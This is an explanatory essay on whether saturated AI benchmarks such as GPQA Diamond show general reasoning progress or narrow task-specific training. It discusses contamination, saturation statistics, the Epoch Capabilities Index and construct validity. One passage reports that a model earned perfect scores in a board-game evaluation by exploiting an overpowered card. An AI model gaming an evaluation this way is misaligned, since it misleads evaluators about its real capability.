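# Does benchmark saturation show general progress in AI reasoning, or a series of narrow puzzles solved?

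## Benchmarks, saturation and the two readings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The best-known ones test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on questions in mathematics, science, law or programming, and the score is usually the percentage of right answers. In recent years, researchers have published many tests that the best models mostly failed at first but soon scored near the maximum on. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so close to its maximum, or to each other, that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months.

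People disagree about what benchmark saturation means. On the general-progress reading, rising scores mostly reflect one broad ability that also improves performance on tasks nobody prepared the models for. On the narrow-puzzle reading, they mostly reflect separate fixes for separate kinds of task, with little carry-over (improvement on one task caused by training on others). A score of 95% is compatible with either reading, so choosing between them requires evidence about how models reached that score and what else they can do.

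### How GPQA works

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has gone from release to saturation. David Rein and seven colleagues released it in November 2023 as 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that a specialist could answer but an intelligent non-specialist with a search engine could not. Someone holding or pursuing a PhD in the field wrote each question. A second specialist answered it and commented, the writer revised it, and another specialist answered the new version. Then three people with similar training in other sciences tried to answer it with unrestricted web access.

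These outsiders spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Specialists got 65%, or 74% after Rein's team excluded clear mistakes that the specialists later recognised. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 39%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark in its experiments.

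Most evaluators now use only the Diamond subset, the smallest of three nested sets. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists their sizes as 546, 448 and 198 questions. A question entered Diamond if the specialists agreed on the answer and at most one of the three outsiders found it. The specialists scored 81.2% on this subset rather than 100% because the rule also let in questions that one of the two specialists got wrong through a demonstrable mistake. Many later works, including *USA*, give 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond, but those numbers come from the full set of 546, and using them makes models look better against experts than they are. The 81.2% is also biased, in the experts' favour, because their right answers helped decide which questions got in.

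The test program sends the model a question with four options, asks for a single letter, and compares that letter with the answer key. It does not score the model's reasoning. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public collection of evaluation code, shows one such question. The question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the two levels apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, calculate that uncertainty from the lifetime, and pick the one option that exceeds it.

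Small choices in the set-up still change the score. Anthropic announced 65% on Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs of the same model. That 10-point difference is larger than the current gap between the best model and the fortieth. Epoch attributed it to differences in settings but could not trace it further, because those who report scores often leave out the exact prompt and the amount of randomness they allowed.

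### Why the ceiling lies below 100%

Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer in the key, or no single right answer, so even a model that knows the science perfectly can lose marks on them. The Diamond rule cannot screen out all of these questions, because specialists sometimes agree with the answer key for the wrong reason. Suppose that ten of the 198 questions were flawed. A model with perfect knowledge could then count on only 188 of them, or 95%. It could still score higher by picking the expected letter by luck, or by guessing what the question's writer had in mind. Gains near the top may therefore come as much from predicting the writers' mistakes as from knowing more chemistry.

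Nobody has an exact count of the flawed questions in Diamond, but *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a statistical audit, flagged 6 of the 165 it covered as possibly flawed. The audit models how likely a system of a given ability is to answer each question correctly, and looks for questions that stronger systems are less likely to get right than weaker ones. On these 6, weak models guessed more or less at random, while strong models converged on the same option, which the answer key marks as wrong. Only a specialist could tell whether the key is mistaken or the strong models chose a wrong option that the question writers had designed to attract people who half understand the subject.

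Much larger error rates have been reported for other tests, but they need careful interpretation. Stanford HAI gives a range of invalid questions from 2% on a mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong and colleagues, 2025), which ranks questions by how suspicious the pattern of answers looks and has human reviewers check the top of the list. Each percentage is the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers confirmed as invalid. For GSM8K, that was 21 of 50. Because those 50 were selected as likely to be faulty, the result gives little indication of the error rate in the whole test.

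### From 39% to 96%

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, lists scores for 138 models on its results page, *GPQA Diamond*. The table below shows a few of these scores, plus the highest score listed in October 2026 on *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from another testing firm, Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Released | Score on Diamond | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30.6% | Vals AI |
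| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | Vals AI |
| o1 | late 2024 | 73.2% | Vals AI |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

Scores rose fastest with OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its successor, o3, was the first to pass the specialists' score of 81.2%. Stanford HAI dates this to late 2024 and gives o3's score as 87.7%, somewhat higher than Vals AI later measured. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, pointed out on its podcast that o1 saturated some mathematics benchmarks at once, while GPQA was not saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after its release. He attributes this to the effort put into making GPQA, above all to the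 experts checking one another's questions.

GPQA is now saturated. In the Vals AI table, 21 models from eight or nine developers score between 91.7% and 95.5%, a spread of fewer than eight questions. Chance accounts for much of that spread, since the standard error for a model with a true score of 95% is about 1.5 points, or three questions, on a 198-question test. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it under "Legacy Evaluations". Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as representative of a format that is no longer useful, and proposes harder formats to replace it.

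### How a score can rise

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. Developers train on vast amounts of web text, and GPQA has been public since 2023, so a model may have been trained on the answers before it takes the test. In 2025, critics alleged contamination in Meta's Llama 4 models, which Meta disputed.

Task familiarity is practice on the type of task a benchmark uses, without having seen its questions. A model that has worked through many thousands of other multiple-choice science problems will have learned what plausible wrong options look like and which formulas tend to matter. Its score may therefore overstate how well it would do on science in another form, even though nobody has cheated.

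Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. To train its R1 model, released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had the model write a group of answers to the same problem, graded them with a program that applied fixed rules, and adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely. Developers can do this on a huge scale in mathematics and coding because a program can check the answers and no human has to write out solutions.

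Contamination inflates a score under either reading. The other two are harder to classify. Drilling a model on checkable problems might teach it habits that help everywhere, such as testing an answer before committing to it, or it might teach it only those problems and similar ones. Much of the disagreement between the two readings is about which of these happens, and in what proportion.

### How common saturation is

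GPQA is only one prominent test. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them taken from the reports that large developers publish with their models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but not near that level, for example because all of them are stuck at 30%, they call this stagnation.

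Their measure compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise one would expect in that gap:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. When the gap between the scores is small relative to SE, $S$ approaches 1. The formula uses the best observed score as the ceiling instead of 100%, so a stagnant benchmark can also get a high value. For GPQA Diamond, the top five scores in the Vals AI table give $S$ of about 0.97, well inside the authors' "very high" band.

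By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation ($S$ of at least 0.7). That count depends a good deal on one convention. The noise is calculated as though each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. This makes the noise larger and saturation easier to reach. With the real number of questions, GPQA's $S$ drops from 0.97 to about 0.64, which counts as moderate. Across the whole sample, the same change left only 18% of benchmarks in the same band but hardly altered the ranking from most to least saturated. The ranking is therefore more robust than the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are highly saturated.

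Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, against 42.9% of those from the last two years. The difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the authors considered all the properties together. The effect of size is partly built in, because more questions mean less noise in the formula. The figure for new benchmarks is already notably high. Benchmarks curated by experts held up better than others of comparable age, which agrees with Burnham's account of GPQA, though the authors caution that the groups differ in age and that they cannot identify causes.

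Benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, and the study advises against relying on secrecy to keep a benchmark useful. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed anything short of a very large difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) still uses secrecy, and announced in October that 60% of its main index now comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. The two positions are compatible, since hidden questions can make a score more trustworthy even if they don't keep it low.

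Taken at face value, the finding is evidence against the idea that models do well mainly because they have seen the answers. It does not help to choose between the two readings, because scores on hidden questions could rise under either one. A broad gain in ability would raise them as readily as scores on published questions. Developers training for one type of task after another could also raise them, since they need only a good idea of the subject and format, which become known even when the test set is kept private. Akhtar and colleagues lean towards repeated optimisation against fixed formats as the explanation for saturation, but add that, on a well-made test, saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task.

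### The case for each reading

Those who see general progress start from its breadth. The same few models have saturated tests in chemistry, competition mathematics, programming and language understanding, and successive models tend to improve on many of these tests together, as one would expect if the tests drew on a common ability. This shared improvement also makes it possible to summarise models on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI fits to scores on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the two most recent years of its data as over the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

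Burnham defends a cautious version of this view. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham argued that, short of outright cheating, a model with a high GPQA score can solve other self-contained graduate science problems, and that the benchmark was only ever meant to show this. Burnham also thinks the skills extend somewhat beyond the tests, since coding agents, which write and run software on their own, have proved useful on work that does not obviously resemble any benchmark task. On this view, practice does not count against a model as long as the skill extends beyond the exercises, since people also become good reasoners by solving many problems.

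The narrow-puzzle reading could be true even if nobody cheats. When a developer notices that its model fails at some kind of task, it can collect or create training tasks of that kind until the failure goes away. After a few hundred repetitions, the model will look general to anyone who tests it on the kinds of task testers usually think of, but it will still be weak on the rest. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is a prominent sceptic along these lines. MindStudio, a software vendor whose blog discusses GPQA, cites her writing on contamination and on "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar training examples instead of reasoning.

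Sceptics can point to models failing at tasks that most people find easy. A Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Yet Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right about half the time, compared with 90% for people. In a related experiment, researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models improved on familiar clock styles but not on photographs of real clocks or on dials with unusual features, which fits the narrow reading. However, clock reading depends on vision, so these failures may be poor evidence of how well models reason in text.

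Many people hold a view somewhere in between. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, said on the same podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would manage GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models reached 50%. He calls this a benchmark-reality gap and suspects it will recur, because long, messy real work is hard to reproduce in a test. This is a doubt about construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and someone can share it while believing that the models have become much more capable. Adamczewski also doubts that generalisation is a single quantity. Skills might transfer well between mathematics and programming, for example, but poorly between either of them and office administration.

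Burnham grants that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the apparent generality came from adding more and more kinds of task to the training data. One way to find out would be to keep two unrelated benchmarks hidden, perhaps one of dull temporary office work and one of video games, and see whether scores on both rise at the same time. Even then, Burnham notes, a developer might happen to have bought training tasks that closely resemble one of them.

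## What each reading predicts

Rising benchmark scores alone cannot show which reading is right, because both readings can predict the same scores. An example with invented numbers shows this and suggests what else to look at.

### One ability, three benchmarks

Suppose that every AI model has a single ability $C$, and that every benchmark has a difficulty $D$ on the same scale. The model's chance of getting a question right is

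$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(C-D))}$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The chance follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below. The slope $a$ sets the curve's steepness. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, its curve is steep, so a small gain in ability can raise scores sharply. Scores rise more gradually when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

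Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose to describe each model with one number because it was the simplest option, and they acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), which compares robot-control systems, traces the idea to the Rasch model of 1960, used in educational testing, and to Elo ratings, best known from chess.

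Now set $a = 1$ and take three benchmarks: arithmetic with difficulty 0, chemistry with difficulty 2 and contract law with difficulty 4. A developer releases three models with abilities 0, 2 and 4.

| Model | Arithmetic | Chemistry | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (ability 0) | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Second (ability 2) | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Third (ability 4) | 98% | 88% | 50% |

This looks a lot like the recent history of AI, with the easiest test saturating while the hardest is just becoming informative. The two equal steps in ability raise the arithmetic score by 38 points and then by only 10. A score that levels off near the maximum is therefore not evidence that progress has slowed.

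### The same table from three unrelated skills

Suppose instead that arithmetic, chemistry and law are separate skills, and that training one does not improve the others. Between the first and second releases, the developer spends a few months training each skill in turn, raising each from 0 to 2. It does the same again before the third release. The published scores match the table above exactly.

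The difference would be visible only inside the company, because outsiders rarely get to test unfinished models. After the months spent on arithmetic, the unfinished second model would score 88% in arithmetic but still 12% in chemistry and 2% in law. If there were only one ability, whatever raised arithmetic to 88% would have raised chemistry to 50% and law to 12% at the same time.

Real scores are similarly ambiguous. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability using the answers of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A structure in which one general ability drives several specific ones reproduced the correlations between answers about as well as a structure of distinct but correlated abilities. The general structure better predicted answers left out of the fit (0.94 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a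 third structure, in which the abilities are unconnected, scored 0.95.

In the invented example, a fourth benchmark that the developer has not prepared for, crosswords with difficulty 2, would distinguish between the two readings. If the models have one ability, they will score 12%, 50% and 88% on it. If their skills are unrelated, all three will score 12%, because nothing has raised their crossword skill above 0.

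Progress could also be partly general. If half of every gain made elsewhere carries over to the crossword skill, the scores are 12%, 27% and 50%, so a hidden test can measure how much carries over as well as whether anything does. The robot study, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, allows for this middle case. Developers often tune robot systems separately for each benchmark, so the study gives each system a general capability plus an offset for each benchmark. For language models, such offsets would be small on the general-progress reading and would account for most of the score on the narrow-puzzle reading.

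### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham named the two extremes in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving each one takes completely separate work. Scores still rise together in a contingent world, because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the work.

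AI has fit each of these readings at different times. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

Burnham finds weak evidence for the contingent world in the benchmark scores. One broad component explains most of the pattern, but the next-largest distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which are good at working as agents but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and in a purely deep world that effort should have improved mathematics just as much. The result counts against the extreme version of the deep world, in which models could not specialise at all, but it is compatible with a large general ability and some specialisation.

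A third possibility is that developers train models on so many kinds of task that few are left out. Burnham takes up the writer Steve Newman's question of how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution", meaning within the range of tasks that training covers. Such a model would have many separate skills, as in the contingent world, but would seem general to almost all its users. Burnham sees no limit to this in principle, but every gain would have to be paid for, so progress would continue only as long as the investment did.

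Broad coverage makes hidden tests harder to interpret, since the developer may happen to have trained on something similar. A large collection of hidden tests would be more informative than one or two. Suppose a model averages about 80% on ten hidden tests of equal difficulty. If the model has a general ability, it should score around 80% on each. If it has separate skills that cover only nine of the tests, it could score 88% on those and 12% on the tenth, and the average alone would not show the difference.

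Some people expect that training models on enough different tasks will give them skills that carry over to new ones. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, compares this to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could pick up many new tasks from a few examples after training on a huge range of text. Its paper *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* predicts a similar jump for reinforcement learning once models have trained on tens of thousands of years' worth of tasks. This is a forecast rather than a result, and Mechanize would profit from selling those tasks.

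In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) agree that breadth matters but argue that adding tasks is not enough, and that agents need to practise in environments with different rules. On this view, an agent would learn less about handling unfamiliar software from a thousand exercises in one spreadsheet program than from a few exercises in each of many programs.

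Models may be able to do a task they haven't practised as a whole by combining skills they already have. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 says that models often handle requests outside their training data when these combine things they have seen, especially in coding. Twenty skills make 190 possible pairs, so models could handle many more tasks than a list of their training tasks suggests. If skills combine this way, a model can also be partly prepared for a task that is new to it.

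Sceptics answer that people need far less preparation than this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were paying a supply chain of companies to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were close to learning on the job as people do.

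### Six ways to tell the readings apart

No theory predicts how much carry-over to expect. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", in a post quoted in Turing Post's *We Don't Know What They Know*. Researchers therefore have to measure carry-over, and the worked example suggests six places to do so.

| Evidence | If progress is general | If progress is narrow |
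|---|---|---|
| First scores on unannounced tests | Each new model beats the last | New models do no better than old ones |
| Original and altered questions | Scores are about the same | Scores fall on the altered questions |
| Training on one kind of task | Other kinds improve too | Only the trained kind improves |
| Known failures | Unrelated failures fade together | Failures disappear one by one as developers target them |
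| Training data | One investment lifts many scores | Each gain needs its own data |
| Real work | Improves along with the scores | Lags behind the scores |

Each of these can mislead. A low first score on a new test shows very little, since authors tend to look for questions that current models get wrong, and Burnham suspects that tests get more attention when top models do badly on them. In the worked example, the three models would score 0.03%, 0.2% and 2% on a hidden test of difficulty 8, which looks like no progress even though their general ability rose throughout. The useful comparison is between successive models on a hidden test of moderate difficulty.

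Scores also depend on the test set-up. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers tripled their scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar puzzle games, by enabling two settings. High scores can be just as misleading. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of the board game Earthborne Rangers and scored far below expert humans. By October, GPT-6 Astra had earned perfect scores in more than half of its attempts. According to the list of reports on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned.

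Altered questions are an unreliable test of memorisation when the new version is harder in its own right. If rewording raises the difficulty by 1, the formula takes a model from 88% to 73% without any memorisation. A stronger model that started at 98% would drop only to 95%. It would look more robust only because the curve flattens near the top.

The absence of a gap does not prove much either, because changing the names and numbers in a question exposes a memorised answer but not familiarity with the type of task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000 and may solve the next without real reasoning.

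Training experiments come closest to the worked example, because researchers can train on one task and test on another. But the tasks may share something trivial, such as an answer format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% require answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for models. Training that only teaches a model to lay out its answers correctly could therefore raise its scores on many unrelated tests. A negative result can also mislead, because a small model that shows no carry-over after brief training may be a poor guide to a much larger one.

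The timing of when failures disappear is hard to interpret. The models in the worked example have a single ability, yet they reach 50% in arithmetic first, then in chemistry, then in law, because the tests differ in difficulty. Failures that disappear one by one therefore don't prove that each was fixed separately. Stronger evidence of separate fixes would be failures disappearing in the order in which they attracted publicity, with hard ones sometimes going before easy ones. A developer can also release dozens of separate fixes at once, which makes them look like a single general improvement.

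Plenty of evidence shows that developers buy specialised data. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* names more than half a dozen companies that build practice versions of workplace software such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. Developers evidently find this data worth paying for, but Burnham points out that they could be buying it even if skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over very well to other tasks. In *How bad data teaches models to write*, from the data vendor Mechanize, one speaker explains that a training run typically uses each task only a couple of times because repetition gives too little generalisation. To find out whether a gain depended on a particular batch of data, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it.

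Performance on real work can also mislead as a test of which reading is right. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) list several ways this can happen in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An agent may be able to do a job but fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or reaches a website's usage limit. A person can help it past such obstacles, but then it is harder to tell how much the agent achieved alone. An agent with internet access may also find a ready-made solution online.

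The same researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after forgetting where it had stored some login details. One success shows that an agent can do this, but is little evidence of how often it would succeed. Success at real work would not rule out broad coverage either, because developers can train for app publishing as well as for chemistry questions.

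### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

The question of construct validity underlies these practical problems. Psychologists developed the concept for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity, which set quite different standards for a benchmark meant to measure reasoning.

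Under the strictest account, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a reasoning test is valid only if reasoning exists inside the model and differences in it cause the differences in scores. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl defined an ability by its relations to other abilities, so a reasoning test should correlate with tests of abilities such as memory and planning in the way theory predicts. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked whether the evidence supports a particular use of the score. For example, a GPQA score might support conclusions about similar science questions but not about running a laboratory.

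Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models, partly because research on how models work internally has so far identified mechanisms only for fairly narrow behaviours. But their standard is weaker when developers train for everything at once. Scores on different tests would then rise together even in the contingent world, so a benchmark could show many of the expected correlations without any shared ability behind them. The correlations would be better evidence if they included tests that no developer had prepared for.

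The same problem limits comparisons with human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in their performance, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Few people have practised for every test they take, so a shared ability is a natural explanation. That explanation is weaker for a language model, because its developers can prepare it for all the tests. The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai have suggested that language models may show "artificial achievement" rather than intelligence, much as an exam result can reflect teaching as well as talent.

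In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make the more radical objection that no finite set of tasks can measure general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has an odd assortment of rooms, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

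They see the same arbitrariness in two benchmarks that researchers treated as general. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from an English dictionary database built for another purpose, and 45% of its images came from the United States. The creators of GLUE, a test of language understanding, collected 30 proposals from colleagues and chose among them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. Neither team derived its tasks from a theory of vision or language.

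Raji and colleagues say that adding more tasks would not help, just as extra rooms would not complete Grover's museum. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, clearly described tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what changes. Their argument is persuasive against the claim that a high GLUE score amounts to understanding language. It also applies to large collections of benchmarks, since these too reflect what researchers found interesting and easy to grade.

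But a test can predict performance on tasks it does not contain. In the worked example, if models have a single ability, an arithmetic score predicts the crossword score even though the arithmetic test has no crosswords in it. Whether a real benchmark does this is an empirical question, and the fact that no benchmark can be complete does not settle it.

When researchers repeated the process used to collect ImageNet's images, models' accuracy fell by 12% on the new images, according to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). The ranking of models was much more stable. In one version of a remade test, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), none of the top 12 models moved by more than one place. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), ImageNet scores are also a poor guide to accuracy on other image collections, but models that rank higher on ImageNet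 tend to do better on those collections too. Rankings can therefore be enough to track progress, though they do not show how capable the best model is.

Ho and colleagues tested whether a language model's overall score across benchmarks could predict its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The overall score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizon between models on a logarithmic scale. GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for individual benchmarks was 62%, although more than half of the benchmarks had too little data to include. These are strong relationships, but newer models tend to have both higher scores and longer time horizons, so some of the correlation would appear even if the two depended on different skills.

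A proxy can also stop predicting once developers optimise for it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task defined precisely enough to serve as a benchmark can also be trained for. Their example is a model that always guesses when unsure, which will gain it marks on multiple-choice medical exams but would make it worse at helping doctors decide on treatment.

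## Statistical studies of scores across many benchmarks

If one ability lies behind many benchmarks, models that do well on one should also do well on the others. Researchers have checked this by comparing many models' scores across many benchmarks, and they found that scores on different benchmarks have a strong positive correlation. It is harder to explain why.

### How closely benchmarks agree

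A rank correlation measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Suppose five models take a mathematics test and a coding test. If the best model in mathematics comes third in coding, and the next two each move up a place, the rank correlation is 0.7. Ranks suit benchmark scores because a gap of five points can mean little on one test and a lot on another that is nearly saturated.

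Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks (15, according to its method note), chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (Epoch used mathematics, coding, reasoning and other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category. If training helped only with closely related problems, one might expect a larger difference.

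Some of these correlations rest on very few models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. Release dates also affect the correlations because, as Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models separated by years differ on almost any task. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would put those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

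### One large component and one small one

Principal component analysis finds patterns across the whole table of scores, not just between pairs of benchmarks. The first component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The second is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If 20 benchmarks had nothing in common, each component would account for about 5% of the variation, whereas the first would account for all of it if they all measured the same thing.

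In Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, which used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, the first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The twelve most important benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A model with a high value on this component is therefore good at most of the tests rather than at one group of them.

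Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component, which sets Claude models apart, gives positive weight to The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which involves operating a computer. It gives negative weight to video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, although the calculation didn't include who made each model.

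The remaining variation is not necessarily measurement error. A skill that helps with only one benchmark doesn't affect scores on the others, so this method cannot distinguish it from noise. The narrow fixes that sceptics describe could account for a good part of the unexplained half. The explained half may also be somewhat too large, because many scores were missing and Burnham estimated each from the five most similar models, which can make models look more consistent than they are.

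### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

The ECI assumes that one number per model is enough to predict its benchmark scores, and the prediction errors show where that assumption fails. Ho and colleagues developed the method using the S-shaped formula from the worked example above. The unknowns are a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

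This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that an old model scores 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 12% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. The old model was never tested on the new benchmark, but the formula implies that it would have scored about 2%. Such links are essential because only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs in the original data had a score.

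The data do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the researchers had to choose them. The original paper gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes its use of Bayesian statistics, which give each estimate a range of uncertainty.

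The original fit was good for such a simple formula. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores between models, rising to 81% on those with more than 40. Across all the data, a typical prediction missed by about 10 percentage points. However, the formula had a lot of freedom to fit the scores, with 253 adjustable numbers for 1,324 scores.

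The prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on images. This agrees with Burnham's second component, but both analyses used essentially the same data, so neither independently confirms the other.

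Anthropic's specialisation in software has lasted, though it may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general index with versions calculated from software or mathematics benchmarks alone. Most generations, including recent ones, scored higher on the software index than on the general one. Most scored lower on the mathematics index, but by less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

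These subject-specific versions of the index can show that one company's models are unusually good at coding, but not whether all companies' models have improved faster at coding than at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Are the gains specific to particular benchmarks?

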